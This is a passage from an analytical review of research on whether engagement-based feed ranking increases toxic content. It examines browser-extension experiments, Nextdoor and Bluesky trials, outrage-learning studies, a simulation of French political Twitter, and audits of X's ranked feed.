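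About a third did so anyway. The toxic versions raised the rate by 6.1 percentage points. The hateful sentence raised it by 9.4 points and the insult by 2.8, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. But people rated the hateful version less entertaining than its counterpart (24 against 35 out of 100). They also asked for 62 cents more to transcribe a hundred similar posts, compared with an average price of about $13.60, though this difference was no longer significant when the researchers left out the pilot participants. People found the profane insult slightly more entertaining than the polite version and asked for no more money to transcribe similar posts.

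These results rest on two pairs of sentences, and a complaint about Mondays gives people little reason to look at the replies. Still, they show how clicks can mislead a ranker. People opened the comments more often under a post they enjoyed less, and a click log would record this as interest. Replies are also ambiguous, since users on X often reply to posts that clash with their own values.

### Why did nothing change on Nextdoor?

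Trials much larger than the browser experiment found no effect on engagement. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, report two experiments, each with 100,000 users, on Nextdoor, a network where people use their real names and talk to their neighbours. In the first, in 2022, Nextdoor hid offensive comments only after a user had reported them. By then most people had already seen them, and views of offensive comments fell by only 12%.

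In the second experiment, which began in November 2023, Nextdoor scored posts and comments as soon as people wrote them and hid everything with a Perspective score of 0.70 or more. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Over the next 60 days, the treated users visited as often as the control group and saw as many posts and advertisements. They wrote and reacted as much as before and produced no fewer offensive posts or comments. The average toxicity of the posts they saw did not change significantly either.

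The averages that Grüning and Katsaros report suggest that the filter in the second trial may still have removed too little, although they argue that the trial rules out this objection. Before the trial, about one in every 1,700 posts that users viewed was offensive, so hiding 95% of the offensive posts barely changed the feed. The browser extension hid about one item in 15. Part of this gap comes from the stricter threshold on Nextdoor, and part probably comes from the platform itself.

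The trials show that a platform with little hostile content can hide it without measurably reducing engagement. Users who had seen offensive comments before the trials didn't cut back either. But the trials can't show what would happen on a platform where toxic posts are common. Hiding them there might reduce engagement. Grüning and Katsaros quote a 2018 note in which Mark Zuckerberg wrote that engagement rises on average as a post gets closer to breaking a platform's rules, even when people say afterwards that they disliked it.

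### What people write after reading less toxicity

The browser experiment also tested the second premise, because the extension recorded what participants wrote and never hid it. On days when treated users posted, the average toxicity of their posts and comments fell by 0.011 on Facebook (30% of the average) and 0.019 on Twitter (25%), on a scale from 0 to 1. There was no clear effect on YouTube, where few people commented. The declines were larger among people whose feeds had been more toxic than the median before the trial.

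Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues call this contagion, but it could happen in two ways. People may pick up the tone of what they read, or they may have fewer insults to answer. Either would make a platform less toxic, but only a learned habit would last after the toxic posts returned. In a survey at the end of the trial, treated users judged seven toxic statements much as the control group did, so there was no sign that their standards had shifted. Only half of the participants answered the survey, and the researchers warn against treating the result as definitive.

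The Nextdoor trials had little chance of detecting contagion, which may be why they appear to contradict the contagion result. In the second trial, users wrote an average of one offensive comment per 500 people. By the researchers' own estimate of their precision, they could reliably detect only changes of about 50% or more in that rate, so they would probably have missed an effect of 25% or 30%.

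A field experiment on the social network Bluesky provides stronger contrary evidence. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how the psychologist William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 politically affiliated Americans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one limited the reach of extreme and very frequent posters. People with the engagement feed saw considerably more moral outrage, but their posting, liking and sharing did not differ significantly from the other groups'.

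People with the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, and they underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. These beliefs could eventually affect what they write. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (2023), Brady, Luo and colleagues found that people read more outrage into individual posts than the posters felt, and that this led them to overestimate how much hostility was socially accepted. Over the eight weeks on Bluesky, however, such beliefs did not change what people posted.

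### Learning from likes

A feed can influence what people write through the posts it shows them and through the rewards they get for their own posts. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, followed 7,331 Twitter users through 12.7 million tweets. When users received likes and shares for expressing outrage, they became more likely to express it again later. Moral outrage is anger at what someone sees as a wrong, and it need not be toxic, since a person can write a furious post about a flooded care home without insulting anyone.

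A study of tweets can't fully separate the effect of likes from that of events. A scandal, for example, may bring someone more likes one day and give them more to be angry about the next. Brady and colleagues therefore ran two experiments, with 240 participants in total, which again showed that positive feedback for outrage encouraged more of it. This pattern resembles reinforcement learning, in which people repeat whatever was rewarded, and agrees with a broader finding in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, which fitted reward-learning models to four large social media datasets. In that study's experiment, changing the rate of rewards altered how quickly people posted again, but the experiment did not test the tone of their posts.

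The British Psychological Society's *“Liking” outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future* summarises evidence that people also express more outrage when their friends and followers do, and that those with politically moderate networks respond most strongly to likes and shares. If so, engagement ranking may affect the posts of people in moderate networks more than those of committed partisans, who express outrage with or without encouragement.

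The Bluesky and Nextdoor trials hardly test this second route. They changed what a sample of readers saw, while authors kept getting likes from everyone else. An author on Bluesky with a thousand followers might have had one or two of them in the experiment, too few for the author to notice a difference in rewards. To test whether authors adapt, an experimenter would have to change the ranking for a large part of each author's audience.

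An earlier study of Facebook comments, cited by Grüning and Katsaros, found that people became less likely to write similar comments after the platform removed one and told them it had done so. The study found no effect when the platform only hid the comment. Authors may not learn anything from reduced reach if they don't know about it. But they can see from like counts which posts do well, even if they don't know how the ranker works.

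### Has political language become angrier?

*The Rise of Anger* (2026), a Harvard University working paper, found that policy-related tweets became angrier between 2013 and 2025, as we would expect if people had been learning from ranking to post angrily. The researchers matched Twitter accounts to American voter records and measured the share of policy-related sentences that expressed anger. That share rose by 35% among voters and by 72% among members of Congress. Angry tweets by either group got about 60% more retweets than tweets with no emotion.

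The retweet figure supports the first premise, but less strongly than it seems. It compares angry tweets with unemotional ones, so it doesn't show that angry tweets get more retweets than joyful or hopeful ones. Retweets also depend on how many people see a tweet, which the ranker largely determines. If the ranker already favours angry tweets, some of the 60% results from the ranking and isn't independent evidence of what users prefer. Anger is also a broader property than toxicity.

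The timing fits more than one explanation. An earlier version of the study, *Emotions and Policy Views* (2025), by Algan, Stantcheva and colleagues, dates the sharp rise to 2016, the year Twitter introduced its ranked timeline and the United States elected Donald Trump. The study found that politicians' anger follows changes in who holds power, while citizens' anger has stayed high. Anger has also risen in congressional floor speeches and is now at its highest level there in a century and a half. No algorithm ranks those speeches, although members may give them with online clips in mind.

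French data also suggest that political events played a role. Algan (2026), in *La démocratie émotionnelle est-elle gouvernable?*, reports that anger appears in about 35% of French political posts on X, an increase of more than 66% since the Yellow Vest protests of 2018. Users in both countries had had ranked feeds since about 2016, so ranking alone doesn't easily explain why the clearest French break coincided with a domestic protest movement. Ranking may still have spread and prolonged the anger that the protests set off. Researchers can't use a trend to separate these causes without a comparison group that had no engagement ranking.

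### Ranking as selection

The communication scholar David Clementson argues that research has concentrated too much on individual readers. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (2026), he describes ranking as a selection environment. It rewards some messages, people who post learn which ones spread, and the messages available to everyone gradually change. He offers this as a reason why short experiments can find little effect on readers' opinions even if ranking seriously damages the whole system. If both groups in a trial read posts by people who have already adapted to the ranking, comparing the groups won't reveal that adaptation.

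The article, a commentary published in November 2026, is about misinformation. Its argument applies to toxicity only if toxic posts spread further than other posts and there is some way for a successful tone to persist from one set of posts to the next. For example, people could learn from the likes they receive, or newcomers could copy popular accounts.

Selection can make a platform more hostile even if nobody changes how they write. Suppose 20% of a platform's authors are hostile and the rest are civil, and 5% of the civil authors quit each month because few people see their posts. If no hostile author leaves and nobody new joins, the hostile share reaches 32% after a year. An analyst who tracked individual authors would find that none had become more hostile.

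The argument that ranking changes the supply of toxic posts is hard to test because it applies to an entire platform. A useful test would change the ranking for everyone in some communities and nobody in others, then measure new posts for months. Changes that platforms make for their own reasons, such as Facebook's 2018 decision to give more weight to interactions between users, can also provide evidence. At present, Brady and colleagues' work supports the claim that individuals learn to post more of what draws engagement, but the claim that ranking has changed the supply of toxic posts across a whole platform is a plausible inference.

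### What if toxicity drives people away?

Perspective defines a toxic comment partly by how likely it is to make people leave a discussion. If some people leave the platform altogether, a toxic feed could raise engagement this month but reduce it over several years. Even a small increase in departures could cancel the gain. For example, if a platform loses 2% of its users each month, the average user stays for 50 months. If toxic posts increase everyone's daily use by 10% but also raise the monthly loss to 2.2%, the average user's total use stays the same.

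That is two extra departures a month for every thousand users. In a six-week trial with about 370 people in each group, it would mean roughly 12 departures instead of 11, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance, so the browser experiment can't settle the question. Its effect on engagement was stable from week to week, with no sign that people came to use the cleaner platforms more. Slightly more of the treated group stayed in the study (91% against 87.5%), but the difference wasn't significant, and people who left the study didn't necessarily leave Facebook.

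Longer trials are somewhat reassuring for a platform that wants to reduce toxicity. Grüning and Katsaros followed 40,000 of the Nextdoor users for 200 days and got results consistent with those from the shorter period, though the filter had removed very little. Stray and colleagues tested alternative rankers on Facebook, X and Reddit for several months in 2024 and reported less polarization without a loss of engagement. On Bluesky, people whose feed limited extreme users enjoyed the platform more after the election than people with the engagement feed did.

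All of these studies recruited people who were already using the platforms, so the samples excluded anyone whom abuse had driven away or put off joining. The trials may therefore leave out the people who would gain most from a cleaner feed, while including those who would miss the hostile exchanges. Two experiments suggest that the second group matters. In the browser experiment, engagement fell more among users with above-median exposure to toxicity. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment in which an Indian platform switched off personalized recommendations for randomly chosen users. It attributes most of the resulting fall in toxic sharing to users viewing fewer posts, especially users with the strongest taste for toxic content, and less of it to a change in users' willingness to share such content.

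A follow-up experiment found that hiding toxic posts can make users feel worse. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) studied 664 people and used an extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. Among the treated users, an index of anxiety and depression symptoms rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. They also felt lonelier. This experiment added a group that had random non-toxic posts hidden, and that group showed no such change. The researchers suggest that hostile posts often come from people users know or from their own political side, so hiding them cuts users off from what those people are talking about. The study did not show that the lonelier users then left the platforms.

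Even if toxic posts drive users away in the long run, a platform's income may still depend on how long the remaining users spend there. *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) shows that a platform funded by advertising can profit from content its users would rather not see if that content makes them stay longer. A subscription platform has no such incentive in the model, because harmful content lowers what people will pay. That conclusion assumes that people's choice of platform doesn't depend on how many others use it, which is rarely true of social media.

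## What did the simulation built on French political Twitter find?

Outsiders can't change the ranking for everyone on a platform, but they can simulate it. In *Can Few Lines of Code Change Society?* (2023), Chavalarias, Bouchaud and Panahi built a model of Twitter from the tweets of French political activists. They conclude in this preprint that feeding popularity measures to a self-learning recommender increases "the overall toxicity of the platform" and concentrates social power in the most toxic accounts. On that basis, they suggest that regulators might outlaw some inputs. They published a journal version, *Can a Single Line of Code Change Society?*, in 2024.

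In the simulation, rankers trained to predict shares showed users more negative posts than a chronological feed did. The results are much weaker evidence that popularity measures in particular were responsible, and the model did not measure toxicity.

### A day in the model

The researchers represent the political opinion of each simulated user, or agent, as a point on a circle running from −1 to 1, where the two ends meet. They chose a circle because their map of who retweeted whom showed the French political camps in a ring.

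Every day, each agent publishes some messages, a fixed proportion of them negative. It then scrolls through the previous day's messages from the accounts it follows, in the ranker's order, and stops at some of them to read. An agent with a negativity bias of 1.2 is 1.2 times as likely to stop at a negative message as at any other. After reading a message, the agent may share it with its own followers, and is more likely to if the author's opinion is close to its own. It continues until it has used up its shares for the day or run out of messages.

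Tone affects only whether an agent stops to read a message. After reading a furious message and a calm one from the same author, the agent is equally likely to share either. This is a reasonable simplification, since the browser experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found clearer effects of toxic posts on reading than on liking or sharing. The daily limit on shares is an odder choice for a model of engagement, because a better ranker can't make most agents share more. It only helps them reach their limit sooner, after seeing less of the feed, which makes the feed more selective.

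Sharing a message from author $j$ pulls agent $i$'s opinion towards the author's:

$$o_i \leftarrow o_i + \lambda_i\,(o_j - o_i)$$

The parameter $\lambda_i$ measures how easily the agent is influenced. With $\lambda_i = 0.1$, an agent at 0.20 who shares a message from an author at 0.40 moves to 0.22. An agent's opinion doesn't change when it reads a message without sharing it. The researchers made this assumption because they had data on what people retweeted but not on what people saw.

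Agents also stop following accounts they disagree with. For each account it follows, an agent keeps a running score of disagreement, $\delta$, which it updates every day:

$$\delta \leftarrow 0.9\,(\delta + n\,d)$$

where $n$ is the number of messages it read from that account and $d$ is the distance between their opinions. When $\delta$ passes 0.5, the agent unfollows the account and follows a randomly chosen account two steps away in the network. Suppose an agent reads one message a day from an account at a distance of 0.2. The score goes from 0.18 to 0.34, 0.49 and 0.62, so the agent unfollows on the fourth day. Yet under the sharing rule that the researchers used in the same simulations, it would have shared about 37% of the messages it read at that distance. Real users are probably more patient with people they retweet that often. The researchers picked the values 0.9 and 0.5 themselves,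 because the data couldn't supply them, and report that other values gave qualitatively the same results.

### What came from real data

For most other quantities, Chavalarias and colleagues used the Politoscope, their institute's collection of about 500 million French political tweets from 2016 to 2022. They calibrated the model on data from autumn 2021, in the run-up to a presidential election. They took the daily numbers of tweets and retweets from the 110,000 most active accounts.

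They found the opinion rule above with a genetic algorithm, which recombines candidate formulas and keeps those that fit best. It searched through arithmetic and trigonometric functions for a formula that predicted how users' positions changed, and arrived at the linear rule that opinion modellers had already been using for two decades. After 30 simulated days, more than three quarters of the fitted opinions were within 0.05 of the measured ones. In *D-MODD*, Achitouv and Chavalarias (2026) have since used social media posts about climate change to derive a richer rule, which includes random fluctuations as well as the systematic drift of opinion.

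The retweet data also showed that the probability of sharing a message dropped roughly exponentially as opinions diverged. The drop differed by direction, with people close to Emmanuel Macron more willing to retweet accounts to their right than to their left. The researchers scaled these curves so that an agent always shares a message it has read from somebody with exactly its own opinion. Real users are far more selective. In *Auditing the audits* (2024), a later study that Bouchaud co-wrote, volunteers retweeted about one in every 800 tweets that Twitter displayed to them. The comparison is loose, because the model's rule applies only to messages an agent stops to read, but the simulation may be quite inaccurate about how far people get through a feed before they have shared enough.

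To measure tone, the team used a French language model to label 190,000 tweets as negative or not. The tweets came from only 500 users, so the researchers had to base every agent's share of negative messages on that small sample.

To decide who follows whom, the researchers linked two accounts if one had retweeted or quoted the other. They didn't use Twitter's real list of followers because Twitter's ranker might never have shown a user some of the accounts on it. Retweets and quotes are a sensible substitute for what people saw, but using them means that the simulation's "neutral" pool of posts had already passed through Twitter's ranking. It also gives many agents a small pool.

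As a check, the researchers compared how often one account retweeted another in the simulation and in reality. None of the simulated feeds reproduced the weak ties (up to ten retweets a month). For stronger ties, the ranker with both sentiment and popularity inputs matched the real distribution well, while the chronological feed produced too few such ties. This suggests that the simulated ranker resembles Twitter's in how it ties users to particular accounts. The comparison doesn't show whether the simulated feeds matched the tone of real ones.

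### Four ways to order the same posts

The ranker is an XGBoost model, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. It learns to predict the probability that an agent will share a message, and puts the messages the agent is most likely to share at the top. Platforms kept their rankers' inputs secret when Chavalarias and colleagues designed the model, so the researchers chose two kinds of input that they thought commercial rankers probably used. They compared three versions of the ranker with a chronological feed. The exposure results below come from a simulated month on the real network.

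| Feed | Input features | Average exposure to negative posts | Users above 3.5 times their pool | Opinion groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrono | none (newest first) | same as in the pool | 3.1% | baseline |
| Neg | whether the message is negative; how much of what the user shared before was negative | 26% above the pool, the highest | 2.6% | same as Chrono |
| Pop | the author's average shares; the message's shares so far; how often this user has shared this author | above the pool, but less than Neg | 2.6% | more fragmented |
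| PopNeg | all of the above | above the pool, but less than Neg | 3.6% | more fragmented |

The exposure column shows the algorithmic negativity bias defined earlier, a term Chavalarias introduced in his 2022 book *Toxic Data*. With 26% overexposure, if 40% of the posts from accounts a user follows were negative, about 50% of the posts in the user's feed would be negative.

All four feeds draw on the same pool of posts, so any difference in exposure comes from the order of the posts and from what the agents do in response. This avoids a weakness of most audits, where the recommended feed also contains posts from strangers.

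To measure fragmentation, the researchers identified communities in the simulated retweets and compared the spread of opinion within each community to that of the whole population. Under Pop and PopNeg, opinions were more alike within communities and further apart between them. Opinions within communities were even more alike in the real data. Neg did not have this effect. Pop and PopNeg probably do because both use data on whose messages a user has shared before, so they can keep recommending more from the same people.

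### Are popularity measures to blame?

Pop showed users more negative posts than Chrono did, so the policy conclusion has some basis in the results. The popularity loop described earlier is a plausible mechanism, since Pop doesn't measure tone but favors authors whose negative messages got more shares.

However, Pop differs from Chrono both in using popularity measures and in being a trained ranker. Separating the effects of these two differences would have required another ranker trained on shares but given neither popularity nor sentiment inputs, for example one that used only the topic and the author's opinion, and the researchers didn't run one.

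The comparisons between trained rankers suggest that popularity inputs did not cause the overexposure to negative posts. Neg, which uses the tone of each post but no popularity measures, produced the largest average overexposure. PopNeg adds popularity measures to Neg, and its average was lower, so in this model adding them made the typical feed less negative.

This makes sense because Neg has only two inputs, whether a message is negative and the user's past taste for negative messages. The second is the same for every message in that user's feed, so Neg can give only two different scores within one feed. If it predicts that a user is even slightly more likely to share negative messages, it ranks every negative message above every other message. With popularity inputs, the ranker can instead put a calm post from a favourite author above an angry one from somebody the user rarely shares.

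The label "popularity" also doesn't fit one of Pop's three inputs. Two of them count earlier engagement from all users, so they are popularity measures in the ordinary sense. The third, how often this user has shared this author's posts, describes a personal relationship. Chavalarias and colleagues found that this third input was by far the most informative to the ranker, which they interpret as confirmation bias that the ranker reinforces. A rule against popularity counts would leave this input in place, and the simulation doesn't show what Pop would do with the counts alone.

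Bouchaud's later work used rankers trained on real behaviour and also suggests that personal history matters most. The ranker in *Auditing the audits* learned from 16.7 million tweets shown to volunteers and from the volunteers' 91,129 likes and 20,724 retweets. Its most influential inputs included the tweet's age, the author's similarity to authors the user had recently liked or retweeted, and the overlap between the accounts the user and the author follow. *Skewed perspectives* reports that such rankers favour posts similar to those a user engaged with before. Neither finding rules out an effect of popularity. *Auditing the audits* treated each timeline as independent, so it couldn't capture a feedback loop, where popularity measures should have most of their effect.

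Independent evidence from American tweets supports the simulation's premise about users better than its conclusion about inputs. Youngblood, Stubbersfield and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity bias in the spread of voter fraud conspiracy theory tweets*, fitted a model to retweets from the 2020 US election. The results were consistent with users strongly preferring to retweet negative messages, while how often others had already retweeted a message seemed largely irrelevant. The tweets were all about one conspiracy theory, and Twitter was ranking them at the time, so part of the apparent preference may be an effect of the ranking.

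### What does "up to 300%" show?

The abstracts of both the preprint and the journal version mention users whose overexposure to negative content reaches 300%. High overexposure also occurred in the chronological feed, so it isn't necessarily an effect of engagement ranking. According to the caption to the preprint's chart of individual users, 3.1% of users with the chronological feed had more than 3.5 times the negativity of their pool. That proportion was larger than under Neg or Pop. Only PopNeg had a larger one, by half a percentage point.

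So extreme ratios occur about as often when nothing is learning from engagement. At most, one could attribute the small difference between PopNeg and Chrono in these tails to engagement ranking, but Neg and Pop differ from Chrono by as much in the other direction.

Chance probably explains many of these cases. If the accounts an agent follows wrote 20 messages, two of them negative, and the agent sees five in an order unrelated to tone, there is a 5% chance that both negative messages are among the five. The feed is then 40% negative and the pool 10%, a ratio of 4. Small pools seem to have been common in the simulation. Among agents who followed fewer than ten accounts, the researchers found a highly significant correlation between the number of accounts and overexposure, but it was only 0.02, and a correlation that small normally takes tens of thousands of cases to reach such significance.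 They read it as evidence that a larger pool gives the ranker more negative messages to choose from. The reasoning is sound, but the correlation accounts for only 0.04% of the variation.

Chavalarias and colleagues report that extreme overexposure also affected users with large neighbourhoods and users with no negativity bias of their own. Small samples may therefore not fully explain the overexposure, though a large neighbourhood with very few negative posts can also produce an unstable ratio.

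The ratio is also a poor measure of how unpleasant a feed is. A feed can't be more than 100% negative, so a user whose pool is half negative can never have a ratio above 2. A ratio above 3.5 is possible only if the pool is less than 29% negative. According to a figure cited in the preprint, more than 50% of French political messages in 2022 were negative, so the users with the highest ratios follow unusually mild accounts. Someone whose pool is 5% negative and whose feed is 20% negative has a ratio of 4 but still sees a much less negative feed than most people in the dataset.

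### Who reaches the top 1%?

The finding about influence comes from a different set of simulations. Chavalarias and colleagues reasoned that years of ranking had already shaped the real network, so starting from it would hide most of a ranker's effect on social ties. They instead generated an artificial network of 25,000 agents, in which a few accounts had very many followers, and ran ten two-month simulations for each feed. They looked at the 1% of agents with the most shares per message.

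Agents who posted only negative messages were more than twice as common in the top group as in the population. Agents who were negative half of the time were as common in the group as in the population, and those who never posted anything negative were absent from it under all three trained rankers. The always-negative agents were most over-represented under Neg and PopNeg, the two rankers that had sentiment inputs, so here too the sentiment inputs had more effect than the popularity inputs.

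Negative agents could be more than twice as common in the top 250 as among all agents and still be a small minority there. If 5% of all agents were always negative, they would hold a little over 25 of those 250 places. A small advantage can also be enough to double a group's presence at the very top. If shares per message followed a bell curve, a small group whose average was 0.3 standard deviations above everyone else's would be about twice as common in the top 1%.

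This result concerns who is in the top 1%, not how much of the total influence they have, although the abstracts describe it as a concentration of social power in the hands of the most toxic users. A ranker could replace calm users with angry ones in the top 1% without making influence any more unequal. The simulation in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* has a result on inequality, though not on tone. Giving everyone a chronological feed spread attention more evenly across accounts, with an effect an order of magnitude larger than that of the behavioural interventions it tested, such as prompts to think about accuracy. The chronological feed also reduced retweets by an average of 1.5 per user, although engagement rose in a third of the runs.

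Chavalarias and colleagues acknowledge that the chronological feed also over-represents negative agents. Whatever the order of the feed, users stop more often at negative messages and therefore share more of them, which makes their authors more popular. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) also found that polarized voices gained prominence on a simulated platform with no ranking algorithm. The proper measure of the ranker's effect is therefore the difference between each trained feed and Chrono. The doubling includes both that difference and the imbalance that users produce by themselves.

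### Does it happen "necessarily"?

According to both abstracts, recommenders that only seek to maximize engagement "necessarily" lead to overexposure and polarization. The authors support the overexposure claim with a sensitivity analysis on artificial networks, in which they varied the strength of the agents' negativity bias. Any bias at all produced overexposure, and the strength of the bias hardly changed the amount. They conclude that engagement-based ranking will overexpose users to negative content "with certainty" as long as users favour it over neutral content.

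The researchers estimated users' bias from activity on a platform that was already ranking posts, so their estimate could easily be too high. But an overestimate matters little if the result is nearly the same for a weak bias.

But the result depends partly on how little information the ranker uses. Neg assigns only two scores within a feed, so it produces the same order whether negative messages are 1% or 50% more likely to be shared. With a ranker that used more information, the size of that difference would affect the order. In the earlier worked example, where posts also varied in relevance, cutting the bonus from 20% to 5% would reduce the share of negative posts in the top tenth from 45% to 27%.

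The word "necessarily" also depends on what the researchers held fixed. Agents can't click "not interested", mute an author or quit the platform. Most importantly, all three trained rankers predict only the probability of a share, while Twitter's real ranker also predicted replies and negative feedback. The journal version's subtitle is a claim about the effects of the training target ("optimizing engagement"), but Chavalarias and colleagues varied the input features and kept the target the same. The simulation therefore can't show whether a ranker trained on replies would be worse, or one trained on satisfaction better.

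On polarization, the word conflicts with one of the paper's own results. Neg is trained to maximize shares, like the other two trained rankers, but on the real network it left opinions as diverse as Chrono did. The modularity of the retweet network, a measure of how sharply it divides into communities, didn't depend on the ranker either. On the artificial networks, all three trained rankers increased fragmentation. The paper's explanation, that the real network had already absorbed the effects of earlier ranking, is reasonable. But the stronger result still depends on a random starting network that the paper describes as a rough first approximation.

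### From negative to toxic

The preprint and the journal abstract refer to "toxic users", but the model only sorts messages into negative and not negative. The simulation therefore can't show whether toxic posts have a larger or smaller advantage than other negative posts, which depends on how differently people react to insults and bad news.

Chavalarias and colleagues treat a more negative feed as a more toxic environment. Negativity and toxicity probably overlap a good deal in French political arguments before an election, but how much they overlap affects how far the result applies to toxicity. If a quarter of negative posts were toxic, a 26% rise in negative exposure would also mean a 26% rise in toxic exposure, provided the ranker favoured all negative posts equally. Toxic exposure might not rise at all if the ranker mostly favoured the negative posts that weren't toxic.

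Each agent in the model keeps the share of negative messages it started with, so ranking changes which messages agents see and pass on but not the tone of new ones. Agents therefore don't write more hostile posts, although the phrase "overall toxicity of the platform" also suggests that they do. If real authors learn from likes, as Brady and colleagues found for moral outrage, the model leaves out one way ranking could do more damage.

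In a separate study of real feeds, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, the same team (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) used a browser extension to compare what Twitter showed volunteers with what the accounts they followed had posted. They found that Twitter amplified toxic tweets.

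## Do engagement-ranked feeds show more toxic content than chronological ones?

Engagement-ranked feeds on Twitter and X usually show more toxic content than chronological ones, by a few posts in every hundred. The increase varies a lot between groups of users, and one analysis of Twitter's own records found a slight decrease. A large experiment on Facebook also found more incivility in the ranked feed.

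Most of the evidence comes from audits, in which researchers record what a platform shows people and compare it with a baseline. The main audits of Twitter and X measured different things. In one, readers judged which posts were angry or hostile. Another used a toxicity classifier, and a third measured the personal values that posts express.

### Angrier posts, and what users said they wanted

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues paid Americans who regularly used Twitter to install a browser extension that copied the first ten posts of their ranked feed. An overlay hid the posts during copying. Participants then rated these ten posts and the ten newest posts from accounts they followed, in random order. People could take part up to four times, and the 806 participants supplied 1,730 pairs of feeds. The two feeds in a pair had an average of 2.35 posts in common.

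The table gives average ratings from the supplement to Milli and colleagues' study. Emotion ratings run from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). In the last two rows, "yes" counts as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1.

| Rating | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
| The same, political posts only | 1.13 | 1.44 | +0.75 |
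| Posts hostile to the other political side | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | 0.94 | 1.03 | +0.12 |
| Reader wants to see such posts | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 |
| The same, political posts only | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

Anger changed most, but the last column makes the change look bigger than it was. That column uses the standard deviation of users' average ratings for their chronological feeds, and those averages vary less than the ratings of individual posts. On the rating scale, the average post's anger rating rose from about a third of a step above "not at all" to just over half a step.

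Hostile posts rose by 36%, an increase of about three posts in every hundred. A post counted as hostile if its author expressed even slight anger, frustration or hostility towards a person or group on the other side, so polite frustration with a senator would qualify. Many of these posts would score low on a toxicity classifier.

With the ranked feed, readers felt more of every emotion in the survey, including both happiness and anger. The researchers had predicted that it would make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankers partly on whether users come back. A platform that measures only whether users come back could easily miss the extra anger.

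The last two rows show whether users wanted the posts the ranker chose, which a chronological baseline alone can't measure. Users liked the ranker's choices very slightly better than the chronological feed's overall, but liked its political choices less. Even so, the ranked political posts got more "yes" answers than "no". If the ranker had simply been finding the political posts that people wanted from the accounts they follow, its score for them should have been higher than the chronological feed's.

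The posts people say they want aren't always civil. Milli and colleagues rebuilt each user's feed from the ten posts that the user said they most wanted. These feeds were less angry and less hostile than Twitter's, but nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

Participants were younger than American Twitter users overall, and 77% leaned left. The rise in hostile posts was also significant among right-leaning participants, so the sample's politics can't fully explain it.

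### How many more posts are toxic?

Morosini and colleagues applied a toxicity classifier to both feeds in November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. They opened 1,120 accounts on X and had OpenAI's GPT-4o operate them. They wrote 14 descriptions of imaginary Americans, including details such as age, education and political outlook, and assigned each description to 80 accounts. For every post, GPT-4o decided whether the person described would like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Each account browsed both feeds, in separate sessions.

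In the chronological feed, 3.9% of posts were toxic, compared with about 5.4% in the ranked feed. This is a relative increase of 39.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 14% to 70%. The interval is wide because the researchers rightly based their statistics on the 14 descriptions rather than treating 80 accounts with the same instructions as independent users.

They also counted polarizing posts, which set social groups against each other in a moral conflict, with or without insults. These rose from 14.0% to about 18.5%. The ranked feed added roughly three times as many polarizing posts as toxic ones, although polarizing posts rose by a smaller percentage.

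The average change in toxic posts doesn't represent either political group. Accounts with left-leaning descriptions saw 80% more toxic posts in the ranked feed, while those with right-leaning descriptions saw 4% fewer, a decrease that could be due to chance. Extra right-leaning content doesn't explain the increase by itself, because the ranker showed 22% more of it to left-leaning accounts but also 25% more to right-leaning accounts, which saw no rise in toxicity. The ranker must have either chosen different right-leaning posts for the two groups or drawn the toxic posts from elsewhere, but the results don't show which.

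Other features of the design limit what the 39% can mean:

- The accounts were new, and they chose whom to follow from X's page of suggestions. The chronological baseline therefore consisted largely of accounts that X had recommended.
- Agents could follow authors they met in the ranked feed, whose posts would then appear in the chronological feed as well. This would make the two feeds more alike and the measured increase too small.
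- Agents could not reply or share. Their own angry replies therefore can't have caused the increase, although X's model could still predict replies from what other people had done.
- The schedule allowed for about 190 sessions per account, but the 200,000 or so recorded exposures come to only about 180 posts per account. X often locked accounts until they verified an email address, and many sessions must have been lost or cut short.

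The team also varied the age, gender or location that X could see or infer while keeping the agent's instructions the same. On average, none of these had a statistically significant effect on toxicity after correction for the number of tests.

### Replies to posts that clash with users' values

A ranker that rewards replies could fill a feed with posts that people want to argue with. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues looked for this pattern among 715 American X users in September and October 2024 (*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, 2026). Each participant said how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring for others and security. A language model trained on human ratings labelled the values expressed in posts.

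Their comparison isolates the effect of ranking better than the comparison with artificial users, because posts from strangers couldn't affect the result. They looked only at posts from accounts a person followed and checked which of these reached the ranked feed. Among these posts, X's ranker favoured those about tradition, security and obeying rules, and held back those about caring, dependability and concern for others.

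The researchers compared users with their feeds by ordering the 19 values twice, once by their importance to the user and once by how much the posts expressed them or the ranker promoted them. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means they are reversed. The average correlation was 0.30 between users' values and the posts of the accounts they followed, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their outlook. It was −0.15 between users' values and the ones the ranker promoted. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). A second round of data collection found a gap between the parties again, but with a slightly positive correlation for Republicans.

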